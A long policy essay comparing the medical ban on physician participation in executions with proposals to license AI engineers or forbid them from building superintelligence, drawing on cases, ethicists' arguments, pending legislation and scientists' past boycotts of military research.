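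Punishing health professionals also requires witnesses. Sanhueza survived and could describe her treatment, and former prisoners testified against Fayad. But Chilean torturers usually blindfolded prisoners, which made it hard for survivors to identify a doctor. Most prisoners taken into an execution chamber die there and cannot testify, though Tony Carruthers was one of the few who survived.

When a detainee dies, a public investigation can uncover evidence of what doctors did. An inquest exposed how doctors had treated Biko, and a public inquiry did the same for Mousa. In Uruguay, by contrast, a doctors' ethics panel had received complaints against 78 clinicians by the end of 1985 but had found only three guilty, because the military refused to release documents or let its doctors testify.

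American secrecy has had a similar effect. Texas dismissed the complaint against Mitchell in February 2011, almost four years before the Senate published its findings on the CIA program. Execution secrecy laws can last much longer, because a state that still executes people has little reason to repeal them.

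## Does keeping doctors out do more harm than good?

Nobody knows whether the ban prevents more harm than it causes. It probably leaves some prisoners in pain that a skilled anesthesiologist could have prevented. The ban's defenders think it protects patients' trust and stops states from passing off killing as treatment, but nobody has measured either benefit.

### The case for the ban

Opponents of doctors' involvement think lethal injection misleads people about what an execution is because it looks like medical care. Preparing a prisoner for it is much like setting up an antibiotic drip, and uses the same equipment. *Should Physicians Participate in State-Ordered Executions?* (Boehnlein, 2013) cites the medical ethicist Robert Truog's view that medical ethics would not forbid a doctor from joining a firing squad, because shooting takes no medical skill and the doctor would be acting as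 a citizen. A doctor who gave a lethal injection, however, would be using medical training to kill. The AMA's wording is stricter than Truog's, since it covers any action that directly causes the prisoner's death.

The state also gains respectability from having a doctor at an execution. *Breach of Trust* acknowledges that a doctor might sometimes reduce pain, but says the doctor's presence gives the procedure "an aura of medical legitimacy". Human Rights Watch's *Medical Ethics and Physician Involvement*, a chapter of the same report, argues that the real purpose of involving doctors is efficiency. If doctors refuse, voters have to make up their minds about executions without the reassurance of a doctor's presence.

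Orin Guidry, the president of the anesthesiologists' society who told members to "steer clear" in 2006, worried most about patients' trust. Surgery already frightens people, and a patient about to lose consciousness has to rely entirely on the anesthesiologist. Guidry did not want patients to associate the drugs, or the person giving them, with executions.

Boehnlein adds an argument about consent. Some doctors accept assisted suicide, in which the patient asks to die, but a condemned prisoner has not asked for the injection and cannot refuse it.

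### The case for letting doctors help

David Waisel, an anesthesiologist at Children's Hospital Boston, made the most practical argument against the ban in *Physician Participation in Capital Punishment* (2007). He argued that organized medicine is obliged to let doctors do whatever is necessary for a "good death", including giving the drugs. He thought the choice of drugs mattered less than getting them into the vein and checking that the prisoner was unconscious.

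California's procedure at the time called for five grams of thiopental, ten times the dose that puts a large man to sleep for surgery. If all of it reaches the bloodstream, the prisoner loses consciousness and stops breathing within about a minute. A prisoner who keeps breathing has therefore not received the full dose and may be awake. The second drug paralyzes the muscles and also stops the breathing, so after it is given, nobody watching can tell whether the prisoner is awake. An anesthesiologist would check for consciousness before giving the second drug, for instance by touching the eyelashes to see whether the lids flutter, but in California the staff left the room, sealed the door and injected the drugs from outside.

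Waisel describes two failures that someone who gives anesthetics every day might well have caught:

- **Missouri, 1995:** a strap on the prisoner's arm acted as a tourniquet. When the staff loosened it, all three drugs probably entered his blood together, before the anesthetic had time to work. The coroner called this "a little error".
- **Ohio, 2006:** the first line failed, and the prisoner raised his head and repeatedly said "it don't work". The team placed a second line but then connected the drugs to the first one again.

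In *To Comfort Always* (2001), Kenneth Baum, who trained as both a doctor and a lawyer, makes the moral case for letting doctors take part. He argues that a prisoner who has exhausted every appeal is in effect terminally ill, and that doctors don't abandon other dying patients just because they can't save them. In his view, the prisoner will die with or without a doctor, who can only change how much the death hurts. Carlo Musso, a Georgia doctor who opposes the death penalty but helps with executions, made the comparison more bluntly, saying of the condemned prisoner that "his cancer is a court order", as Alper recounts.

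Baum would let a doctor take part only if the prisoner wants one, though he would assume the prisoner does unless told otherwise. This partly answers Boehnlein. A cancer patient doesn't choose to have cancer but can still choose pain relief, and a prisoner could make a similar choice. Armstrong (2021), in *The prisoner's dilemma*, replies that a condemned prisoner isn't free enough to give valid consent. That seems too strong, since even the sponsors of *Breach of Trust* accepted that death row prisoners can consent to ordinary medical care.

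A bigger problem with the comparison to cancer is that an execution doctor, unlike an oncologist, works for the party causing the death. The state has decided to kill the prisoner and could still change its mind. A doctor's role also depends on the method of execution. When a state uses three drugs, a doctor can claim to provide only the anesthetic while someone else does the killing. Litton (2013), in *Physician Participation in Executions, the Morality of Capital Punishment*, points out that this distinction no longer holds when the state uses a single overdose of a barbiturate, because the anesthetic is also the poison. Tennessee now uses this method, so a doctor there could still check the line but couldn't describe giving the drug as pain relief alone.

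### Does it matter whether the death penalty is wrong?

The AMA, Waisel and Baum all try to settle the question without deciding whether capital punishment is justified. Paul Litton, a University of Missouri law professor also trained in philosophy, argues that the question can't be settled that way.

The complaint that doctors make executions respectable has force only if there is something wrong with the executions. If justice requires the death penalty, making people more comfortable with it is a good thing. Baum himself calls the "aura of medical legitimacy" troubling, but says this is a concern about the death penalty, not about doctors. Litton answers that a doctor who willingly helps with an unjust killing shares some of the blame for it.

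A doctor who helps with an execution is not cleared of complicity just because the prisoner would have died anyway. Similarly, someone who hands a robber a gun is an accomplice even if the robber would have gone ahead without it.

But Litton also thinks there can be good reasons to help with something unjust. He imagines a woman who asks a gynecologist to reconstruct her hymen because her family may kill her if they discover she is not a virgin. The operation lends a little support to an unjust custom, but it may save her life, and that seems to justify it. Likewise, a doctor who thinks executions are wrong might be right to attend one to prevent agony. On Litton's account, the case against taking part is stronger the more unjust the death penalty is and the less suffering the doctor can prevent.

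Litton's argument is convincing about complicity and respectability, but it doesn't refute the argument from trust. Patients might be uneasy about an anesthesiologist who kills prisoners even if every prisoner deserved to die. Litton accepts this in principle, though he doubts it happens.

He doesn't conclude that the AMA should take a side on the death penalty. The association has no special knowledge of criminal justice, and taking either side would alienate members. *The Lancet*, a British medical journal with no members to alienate, went further in a May 2023 editorial, calling on doctors and medical associations to oppose capital punishment itself (summarized in Death Penalty Information Center's *The Lancet Editorial*).

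### What nobody has measured

Baum supports his case with a list of botched lethal injections, which he blames on poorly trained technicians. In Arkansas in 1992, for example, the staff spent more than fifty minutes looking for a vein. But the list can't show that doctors would have done better, because it covers only failures and usually doesn't record whether a doctor took part. Doctors did place the intravenous line in one case on the list, Charles Walker's execution in Illinois in 1990, which took longer because the line was badly positioned and a tube was kinked.

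Even a complete list would be hard to interpret, because doctors may often be called in only after something has gone wrong. In Indiana in 1996, for example, technicians called in a doctor when they couldn't find a vein in Tommie Smith. If this is common, executions involving doctors will look worse than the others, however skilled the doctors are. A fair test would compare executions of similar prisoners with and without a competent doctor, but secrecy laws hide much of the information this would require.

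The AMA's ethics council had no more data than Baum did when it claimed in 1993 that people who aren't doctors could give lethal injections with "no more pain or discomfort for the prisoner". Baum finds the claim ironic because the AMA usually fights to keep nurses from taking over doctors' work. Two Mayo Clinic anesthesiologists, William Lanier and Keith Berge, answered Waisel in the same issue of his journal. According to *Doctors at executions*, they called easing the prisoner's death a "theoretical good" and thought the harm of causing that death was greater.

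Judging by Waisel's account of the drugs, a good anesthesiologist would probably prevent some suffering. It is much less certain that lifting the ban would bring good anesthesiologists to executions. Many would presumably stay away because they dislike the work or fear publicity, and some of the doctors states have found were badly qualified.

There is also little evidence on whether doctors' help keeps the death penalty going. In 2006 a spokesman for California's attorney general accused opponents of trying to make executions impossible by getting courts to require licensed professionals. Some opponents did have a similar goal. In 2009, Alper reports, an organization founded by Sister Helen Prejean, a well-known campaigner against the death penalty, began pressing licensing boards to declare participation unethical, with the stated goal to "make it impossible for states to carry out their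 own protocols".

Sandeep Jauhar, a cardiologist who opposes capital punishment, argued in 2017 that discouraging doctors from taking part will not lead to a ban on executions and will only make prisoners more likely to suffer (quoted in ProCon's *Is Participation in Executions Ethical for Medical Professionals?*). He has been right so far, since states have found other staff and methods.

Doctors could still prolong the death penalty by making it more acceptable to voters. No one seems to have tested whether people would support executions less if they knew that no doctor would attend. In Gallup polls that Baum cites, support for the death penalty fell from 80 percent in 1994 to 68 percent in 2001, when lethal injection was already the usual method. The medical appearance of lethal injection didn't prevent that decline but may have slowed it.

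A doctor who takes part in executions to comfort prisoners can end up helping the execution system in other ways. In June 2011, the Southern Center for Human Rights filed complaints with Georgia's medical board alleging that Musso had illegally imported thiopental and sold it to Kentucky and Tennessee. If the allegation is true, Musso not only eased deaths that would have happened anyway but also supplied a drug that states were struggling to find.

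There is equally little evidence about trust. In the *Thorburn* case of 1998, the California appeals court found no evidence that doctors' participation in executions had affected patients' trust, and Waisel found none either. Baum adds that nobody trusts the church less because a priest accompanies a prisoner to the death chamber, but the comparison is weak because the priest doesn't insert the needle. Baum also suggests that patients might lose trust in doctors who abandon dying prisoners, but he has no evidence for that.

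Litton points out that the ban itself makes the effect on trust hard to detect. News reports about an execution doctor usually mention that medical associations condemn the work, so patients can regard the doctor as an outlier. Even if trust has survived under these conditions, it might not survive if the AMA approved of the work. This is probably the best reason for the AMA to keep its rule despite the lack of evidence, although the precaution may harm prisoners.

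### Should a doctor lose certification for it?

Someone can support the ban and still think the penalty for breaking it should be mild. In *Rethinking the Ethics of Physician Participation in Lethal Injection Execution*, Nelson and Ashby (2011) argued that doctors should decide for themselves whether to take part in executions. They were responding to the anesthesiology board's 2010 decision to revoke the certificates of anesthesiologists who do.

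The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) does not object to private associations censuring or expelling members. But it argues that loss of certification, which can end a career, is too harsh for conduct that neither fully serves medicine's ideals nor clearly betrays them. It suggests that states could copy Washington and Oregon, whose assisted-suicide laws forbid medical organizations to punish doctors who take part.

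Sikora and Fleischman (1999), in *Physician participation in capital punishment*, had argued instead that participation erodes trust in medicine and that professional societies should therefore impose sanctions. Nelson and Ashby's compromise would leave those societies with little to threaten doctors with, because expulsion from an association does them almost no harm.

Some reformers have gone further and counted on doctors to break the rule. A committee of the Constitution Project, an American legal group, recommended that doctors attend executions even if medical associations object. BioEdge reported that three Harvard academics called it cynical to expect some doctors to agree. Such a plan works only if the profession doesn't enforce its ban.

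The anesthesiology board can fairly reply that certification has always covered professional standing as well as skill, and that doctors know the rule before they accept the work. Still, ending a career over harms that nobody has shown is hard to justify. Litton similarly thinks that licensing boards shouldn't discipline doctors who take part to reduce suffering, even where the law allows discipline, because a reasonable person could conclude that the doctors were right to take part.

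### "Someone worse would do it" in AI

Musso's reason for staying is that the work will happen anyway and a careful person will do it better than their replacement would. This reasoning applies well beyond medicine. Many AI researchers who fear superintelligence say much the same about frontier labs, where they expect less cautious people to replace them if they leave. The OpenAI alignment researcher who objected to Geoffrey Miller's call for stigma gave a related reason, saying they worked at the company because they took the risk seriously.

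The argument for taking part is weaker in AI because it is still undecided whether or when superintelligence will be built. A doctor who attends an execution usually doesn't hasten the death, which a court has already ordered, but a careful AI researcher may well hasten superintelligence. Talented researchers speed up a lab's work, and their reputation for caution can help it attract staff and investors, much as a doctor's presence makes an execution look more respectable. Even research meant to make AI systems safer can make them more reliable, and therefore more profitable to develop further.

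Baum's condition about consent has no real equivalent in AI research either. A prisoner can accept or refuse a doctor's help, but a researcher can't ask everyone a superintelligence might kill. The higher stakes do give careful people a stronger reason to stay, provided that their care makes the result safer. Nobody has shown how to keep a superintelligence under control, whereas an anesthesiologist knows how to keep a person unconscious.

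By Litton's reasoning, a researcher who thinks the work is wrong can't justify doing it just because someone else would. They would need good grounds to believe that their presence does more to reduce the danger than to hasten the result. The calculation changes if most of the people capable of the work quit together, because the lab may not find enough replacements to continue at the same pace.

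## What does medicine have that AI research lacks, and could a license supply it?

The medical profession could threaten to revoke the licenses of doctors who helped with executions, even if it rarely carried out the threat. Nobody can threaten AI researchers this way, because most countries don't require a license to build AI. Several writers have proposed creating one, but medicine's rules also depend on things that a new license alone couldn't supply.

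Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared the two fields at a time when at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI. Many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt doubted that they would work as well in AI, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

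- a common aim, and a duty to put a client's interests first
- a long professional history with settled norms
- proven ways of turning principles into practice
- legal and professional accountability

Mittelstadt was thinking mainly of everyday systems, such as software that insurers and courts use. A ban on building superintelligence is a much narrower demand, and some of the four differences matter less for it.

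### Do the four differences matter for superintelligence?

Doctors disagree about treatments, but they share the aim of keeping patients healthy and have a legal duty to them. AI developers have no patients, and their main duties are to their company and its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect. The AMA's argument from the healer's role doesn't apply to AI, because a researcher who trains a superintelligence isn't breaking a promise to heal anyone.

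A ban in AI would have to rest on a duty to the public. Sharma cites accounting as a profession that acquired such a duty. Accountants used to put the companies that hired them first, which contributed to several financial crises. After each crisis, the profession came under pressure to protect investors too, and courts eventually let outsiders sue professionals whose carelessness had harmed them.

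Researchers' interests are also closer to the public's on extinction than on insurance prices, since the researchers would die too. The two groups disagree mainly about how likely extinction is, and wanting to prevent it doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Medicine has a much longer history of developing its own ethical rules. The AMA wrote its first code in 1847, and the profession has revised its rules after its worst failures, including the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study. Mittelstadt thought AI had been through nothing comparable. A norm against superintelligence has to come before the disaster it is meant to prevent, because there may be nobody left to learn from it. The execution ban is mildly encouraging, since the AMA adopted it two years before the first lethal injection. But the AMA could appeal to an ancient oath that every doctor had heard of, and AI researchers have no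 equivalent.

The third difference matters less for a ban. Hospitals have ethics committees and past cases to draw on, while AI developers often get only a word like "fairness", which people can interpret in incompatible ways. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups. The developers recognized transparency as a goal but didn't formally pursue it, and one interviewee described the team's responsibility as keeping the project on schedule.

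A ban on one kind of work requires a list of forbidden acts, but it doesn't require anyone to weigh fairness against accuracy. Even the AMA took 12 years to write such a list for executions.

Accountability is the widest gap. Patients can sue doctors for malpractice, and licensing boards can end their careers. AI developers mostly have codes of ethics, which do little on their own. Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies, which found that a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless an organization made it part of its culture and enforced it. Corrêa and colleagues describe an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, which found no evidence that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) influenced their decisions in ethical dilemmas.

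No medical board is known to have revoked a doctor's license for taking part in an execution, partly because state law was an obstacle. Creating the same legal powers for AI research wouldn't be enough unless someone was also willing and able to use them.

### What can computing associations do to a member?

The ACM and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) are two of the largest professional associations in computing. Both have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt points out that their only formal penalty is expulsion, which doesn't affect anyone's ability to work. An expelled member could still train models at a frontier lab.

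Both associations also publish journals and run conferences, so they could in principle refuse a person's papers. That would hurt a university researcher more than an engineer whose employer keeps its methods secret.

There is no well-known case of either association expelling a member over the kind of AI they built. Neither code singles out building superintelligence, so it would be hard to say which rule someone who built it had broken. Mittelstadt describes both codes as short and theoretical, while the AMA's code gives detailed opinions on many medical practices.

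Britain's professional body for computing, BCS, is in a similar position. It grants Chartered status, a mark of professional standing, and can take it away. In 2024 BCS promised to discipline any member whom it found at fault after the public inquiry into the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office had prosecuted branch managers on the evidence of faulty software. But its president, Alastair Revell, conceded that "we can't stop people from practising", according to Turner, in *Should Unethical AI Bosses Be ‘Struck Off’ Like Doctors?*

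### A software license that few people wanted

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, treating their work as a branch of engineering. The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable.

The United States got its first national licensing exam for software engineers in 2013. The Texas engineering board developed it with two IEEE bodies and the National Society of Professional Engineers, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which ran the exam, reported that only 81 people had taken it in five sittings and that 19 had registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and it announced that it would drop this one after April 2019.

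IEEE-USA partly blamed the entry requirements. Candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, which many competent software engineers had never studied for. Those who were prepared for it could take a computer engineering exam instead.

Another, simpler reason is probably that hardly any software engineer needed the license to get a job. An optional AI license would likely fail the same way. The people most determined to build superintelligence would be the least likely to apply, so a license could restrain them only if the law required it.

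### Four proposals for AI

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) proposes a compulsory license so that developers can refuse unethical work without losing their jobs to someone less scrupulous. Sharma would license the engineers who build commercial AI. BCS wants a public register, and Siafakas, the lung specialist, wants an oath.

| Proposal | Who it would cover | Heaviest penalty | Who would impose it |
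|---|---|---|---|
| Strümke and colleagues | Developers of medium- and high-risk AI | Loss of the license | Not specified, though national organizations would keep registers and write the code |
| Sharma | Engineers who build commercial AI products | Loss of the license, or damages for malpractice | A federal licensing board, or a court |
| BCS | People in high-stakes computing jobs, including managers | Removal from the register, and with it the right to do the work | BCS |
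| Siafakas | Computer science students, AI scientists, programmers and others | Loss of the right to work in AI | Not specified |

Strümke and colleagues start from a problem that developers have described to them at conferences. A team building a hiring tool discovers that it discriminates against minorities, and fixing the bias would make the product perform worse. The developers complain, and management hints that it could replace them. If one developer in ten refuses, that person loses a job and the company gives the work to the other nine, but if all ten refuse, the company has nobody to do the work.

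A compulsory license with a single code is meant to protect developers who refuse work that the code forbids. An employer would gain little by firing them, since any licensed replacement would have to follow the same rules. Strümke and colleagues think this would help companies too, because a company that holds back alone may lose to its competitors, but no competitor can go ahead if no developer will do the work.

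They take medicine as their model and write that its public codes let doctors refuse unethical work without fear of the consequences. They admit that the system isn't foolproof. Kim Thorburn, for example, missed out on a promotion at San Quentin after refusing to work on executions. A code protects the people who obey it only if almost everyone else obeys it too, or fears the penalty for breaking it.

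Sharma relies more on the courts. Engineers would write their own standards, and anyone harmed by work that fell below those standards could sue for malpractice. Employers would probably pay for the engineers' insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and would then have a reason not to demand reckless work. Sharma also wants engineers to be able to refuse a project, and cites the medical bans on executions and torture as precedents.

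The BCS proposal is the only one of the four that clearly covers managers, which matters because executives decide what a company builds and often have no technical training. Under its 2024 manifesto, people in fields such as AI would need Chartered status to work and would have to renew it regularly. BCS also wants safe ways for staff to report unethical orders. Futurescot reported that in BCS's own survey, about 19 percent of IT professionals said they had faced an ethical challenge at work in 2023.

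Siafakas drafted an oath that would require little of governments and a great deal of the scientists who swear it. They would promise to prevent misconduct "even if my life is in danger". New scientists would swear the oath at graduation or when they receive a license to practice, although AI scientists have no such license. The oath includes an outright ban on using AI to develop lethal weapons, but no equivalent ban on superintelligence.

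Another doctor, Suskind (2025), has since taken up the idea. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, she wrote that she thought of AI engineers after watching her son recite medicine's promise to do no harm.

### What have legislators proposed since 2025?

American legislators have recently taken an interest in AI and licenses, but mostly to stop chatbots from doing the work of licensed professionals. A New York bill, S7263, would let people sue a chatbot's owner if they were harmed by relying on its medical, legal or other professional advice. Telling users they were talking to an AI would not protect the owner, according to CLEAR's *New York bill on AI and unauthorized practice of a profession*. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026), the bill's sponsor, compares such a chatbot to a person who pretends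 to be a doctor.

New Hampshire's SB640 would forbid using AI to provide any service that requires a license, unless a license holder provides it. The bill had reached the second chamber by mid-March 2026 (BillTrack50, *NH SB640*, 2025).

In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives released a draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It includes a license for independent verification organizations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026). The license would be for these organizations, not for the engineers whose work they check.

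None of these bills would require AI engineers to hold a license. There was still little federal law on AI of any kind in August 2026. *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from the law firm Steptoe, showed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images posted without consent.

### Could a license stop an engineer from training a superintelligence?

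Under Sharma's proposal, Congress would set up a federal licensing board that included engineers and members of the public. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma 2023) would let the board decide who needs a license, because the technology changes too fast for a fixed definition in law. The later, longer version of the proposal clearly counts training a model as AI engineering, but leaves open whether collecting the training data counts too.

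Engineers would risk their licenses by breaking the board's technical or ethical standards, for example by failing to check training data for bias. A case would go through four stages:

1. A colleague or a member of the public complains to the board.
2. The board investigates and, if the complaint is serious, holds a formal hearing.
3. It imposes a penalty, which could be a fine, extra training, suspension or loss of the license.
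4. Either side can appeal.

Sharma worries that engineers would be lenient with one another and suggests letting a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards.

In a large team, the person who gave final approval would answer for all of the work. Sharma bases this rule on the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The civil engineers' professional society held the engineer whose seal was on the design responsible for all of it, including the parts others had handled.

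Now suppose that an engineer at a frontier lab trains a superintelligent system on the company's orders and with the government's approval.

The engineer might not need a license. Sharma would require one only for commercial products and would exempt research labs, since they aren't building products for the public. A company could therefore train the system for its own use and need licenses only when it wanted to sell it. But a superintelligence could be dangerous before anyone sold it, so the exemption would have to end at some level of capability. The license that Strümke and colleagues propose depends on risk instead of sales, and would work better here if it also covered research.

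If the engineer did need a license, the board would also need a specific rule against the work, because a general duty to work carefully would not be enough. Courts would compare the engineer with respected colleagues, and Sharma would accept even a minority approach if responsible experts supported it. Someone who trained a superintelligence using the same methods as the other frontier labs would probably pass that test.

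Sharma's proposal allows the profession to forbid a whole category of work. In one of her examples, the profession bans the open release of very capable models, so Meta can no longer order its engineers to release one. A ban on training superintelligence would be the same kind of rule.

Under that rule, an engineer could not use the company's orders as a defense. The engineer could tell the company that obeying would end their career, and a licensed replacement would have to say the same.

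The government's approval would be a much better defense. If officials had merely raised no objection, the board could still revoke the license. But if Congress had passed a law ordering the project, the engineer could cite the North Carolina ruling that a licensing board can't forbid what its legislature orders. That ruling doesn't bind federal courts, but its reasoning fits because Congress would have created this board, as the state legislature created North Carolina's. Sharma argues that engineers are a better safeguard than the government against work the government supports, such as police facial recognition, but a government-issued license would do little to help them resist such work.

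A private certificate, like the one anesthesiologists can lose, would avoid this problem because its rules wouldn't need the government's permission. But the threat of losing it works only if employers require it, and a lab that wanted to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to require a certificate that forbade that work. Insurers or large customers might insist on the certificate, but probably only after it had become common.

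Malpractice law would add little protection against extinction, because no one would be left to sue. It could punish an engineer for a smaller accident before then. An insurer might also refuse in advance to cover an AI project, which could be a real obstacle if the law required insurance.

### Objections to licensing

Some critics think AI is too young to have standards that a board could enforce. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has suggested holding software developers to a professional standard in malpractice cases, doubts the idea suits AI engineers. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a profession can forbid its worst practices before it agrees on the best ones. Standards also take effort to write; the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders took thousands of experts six years.

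In an interview with Fordham, Sharma added that a profession can accept several schools of thought at once. This tolerance makes ordinary licensing easier, but it would also protect researchers who believe superintelligence can be built safely. A flat ban on building it would have to overrule them, as the AMA's ban overrules doctors who are willing to take part in executions.

A license also needs a workable definition of an AI developer. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that many people who build AI already belong to other professions, and that companies could claim their employees aren't AI developers. They say governments must remove these obstacles, but don't explain in detail how.

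Strümke and colleagues fear that large companies would "support" a professional organization and quietly shape its code. The American Psychological Association's dealings with the Pentagon show that even an old, well-established association can be influenced by an outside institution. Licensing boards can also serve their own members by keeping newcomers out. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians.

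Sharma would respond with generous public funding, open disciplinary proceedings and more board members who don't practice in the field. Antitrust law is another check. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, exposing licensing boards to antitrust claims unless the state had clearly approved their policy and actively supervised it. These measures should help against boards that shut out competitors. They would help less if most people who understood frontier models worked for a few labs, because even an independent board would depend on those people's advice.

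Licensing could also drive the work abroad. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, has mixed feelings about licensing and wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that it had never seemed feasible to him. One of his readers asked how a license could prevent human extinction if other countries didn't require one. Sharma responds to a related worry, that licensing would slow innovation, by saying she doesn't mind if fewer products reach the market as long as research stays free. That is a reasonable defense of rules for products, but it doesn't help with superintelligence, where the research itself may be the danger.

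Strümke and colleagues propose that developers agree on core principles internationally and that each country handle certification. Medicine works much the same way, yet doctors have helped with torture in dozens of countries. A national license might still slow a lab down, because some of its researchers would be unwilling to emigrate to avoid it.

In the United States, the First Amendment would limit what a license could cover. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A law that required a license to publish code or research would therefore be vulnerable in court. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court also declined to treat speech by licensed professionals as a separate category with less protection.

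But governments can regulate what code does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, though it accepted that the program was a form of speech. A rule against running a very large training project would probably be safer in court than a rule against writing about how to do it.

Mittelstadt raises a different concern, that professional codes draw attention to unethical individuals and away from the companies that employ them. He still favors licensing developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems like facial recognition for the police, but he wants ethical rules for companies as well. The case of the superintelligence engineer supports him, because the company chose the project but a licensing board could punish only the engineer who carried it out.

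### Why would AI engineers accept a license?

People often tell Sharma that the technology industry is too libertarian to accept licensing. In the interview with Fordham, she answered that doctors hadn't wanted it either, and that they lobbied to get rid of it until patients began "suing them out of existence", then lobbied to bring it in.

Patients in 19th-century America had many grounds to sue their doctors. By one account that Sharma cites, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s couldn't write. Some surgeons wiped their noses and then probed open wounds with their bare hands. Licensing helped trained doctors distinguish themselves from quacks. Trained doctors also gained some protection in malpractice suits, because courts judged them by what other doctors would have done rather than by what a jury thought reasonable.

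Sharma expects AI engineers to change their minds in a similar way if the public turns against AI and starts to win large lawsuits. She thinks Congress could also push them toward licensing by threatening something stricter, but doubts that it will.

Congress could instead give AI developers legal protection without licensing them. The RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their training data and how they evaluate their models. Doctors, lawyers and engineers who use AI would remain liable for malpractice, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. If the bill became law, developers would have much less reason to seek licensing for the legal protection that made it attractive to doctors.

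Even successful lawsuits might lead to a license that is poorly suited to stopping superintelligence. People sue over products that have already hurt them, so engineers seeking protection from lawsuits would mostly need standards for careful work. Banning one kind of work is a separate step. American doctors, for example, had been licensed for most of a century before the AMA told them not to take part in executions.

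## Have scientists without licenses stopped colleagues from doing condemned work?

Scientists without a licensing board have often organized against a particular kind of work but have rarely stopped it. Their quickest success, a 2018 boycott of a South Korean university, lasted less than a week and won a promise from the university. In the one case where an individual researcher was severely punished, an employer and a court imposed the penalties.

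| Work | Who organized against it | How many joined | Penalty for taking part | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defense, 1985–86 | Four physicists | 6,500 in the US by May 1986 | None | It continued, with less money than the president wanted |
| The Army's Human Terrain System, 2007 | The American Anthropological Association and a network of critics | The association's board, for the whole body | Disapproval | It grew for years and ended in 2014 |
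| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Nobody in particular | Many scientists, informally | Dismissal, prison and a fine | Three children had been born or were on the way |
| Mirror-image bacteria, since 2024 | 38 researchers | Nearly 100 signed a 2025 statement | None so far | Nobody has made one |
| A weapons laboratory at KAIST, 2018 | Toby Walsh, an AI professor | More than 50 | Loss of foreign collaborators | The university promised not to build autonomous weapons |
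| Autonomous weapons in general, 2018 | The Future of Life Institute | More than 2,400 people | None | It continued |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google employees | About 4,000 | None | Google withdrew and other companies took over |

### The missile-defense pledge

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The next year his Strategic Defense Initiative, known as Star Wars, opened an office to bring universities into the research. "People go where the bucks are," said the office's director, James Ionson, whom Steve Nadis quotes in *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the magazine *Science for the People*.

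Four physicists set out to prove Ionson wrong in the summer of 1985. John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois and Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell circulated a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept" money from the program. They argued in the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, that anyone who took the money would lend their university's name to the program and help it win support in Congress. Opponents of execution doctors similarly argue that a doctor's participation makes executions seem respectable.

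By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Nadis later counted more than 12,000 signers worldwide.

Most of the signers were at universities, where researchers choose which grants to apply for. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* explained in June 1986 that staff at government and industrial laboratories had little say over where their funding came from, so for some of them the pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. Critics in the laboratories instead circulated a letter that asked Congress to limit the program but did not commit signers to refuse the work.

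A colleague who took the money risked little. Some critics at Cornell had wanted to ban the research from campus but gave up the idea. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, told Physics Today in 1985 that he saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do the work. He believed the critics had realized that making research depend on political and moral judgments would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent.

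The people who refused had more to fear. In *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, a newspaper report of the time, organizers warned that signers might lose funding because the military by then supplied so much research money. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told the Senate that he wasn't interested in funding people who publicly rejected the department's aims, "even for basic research".

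The Strategic Defense Initiative had plenty of applicants. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reports that the program's university office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only a tenth of them. The program's spending at universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, then fell to $101 million in 1987 (all in 1982 dollars). Some recipients had little interest in missiles. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer who used the money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

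Ionson did not concede that losing so many eminent physicists did any harm, and said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". He had an obvious reason to play down the loss. But his claim that most signers worked in irrelevant fields was at least partly true, because the program was mostly engineering and included very little basic research.

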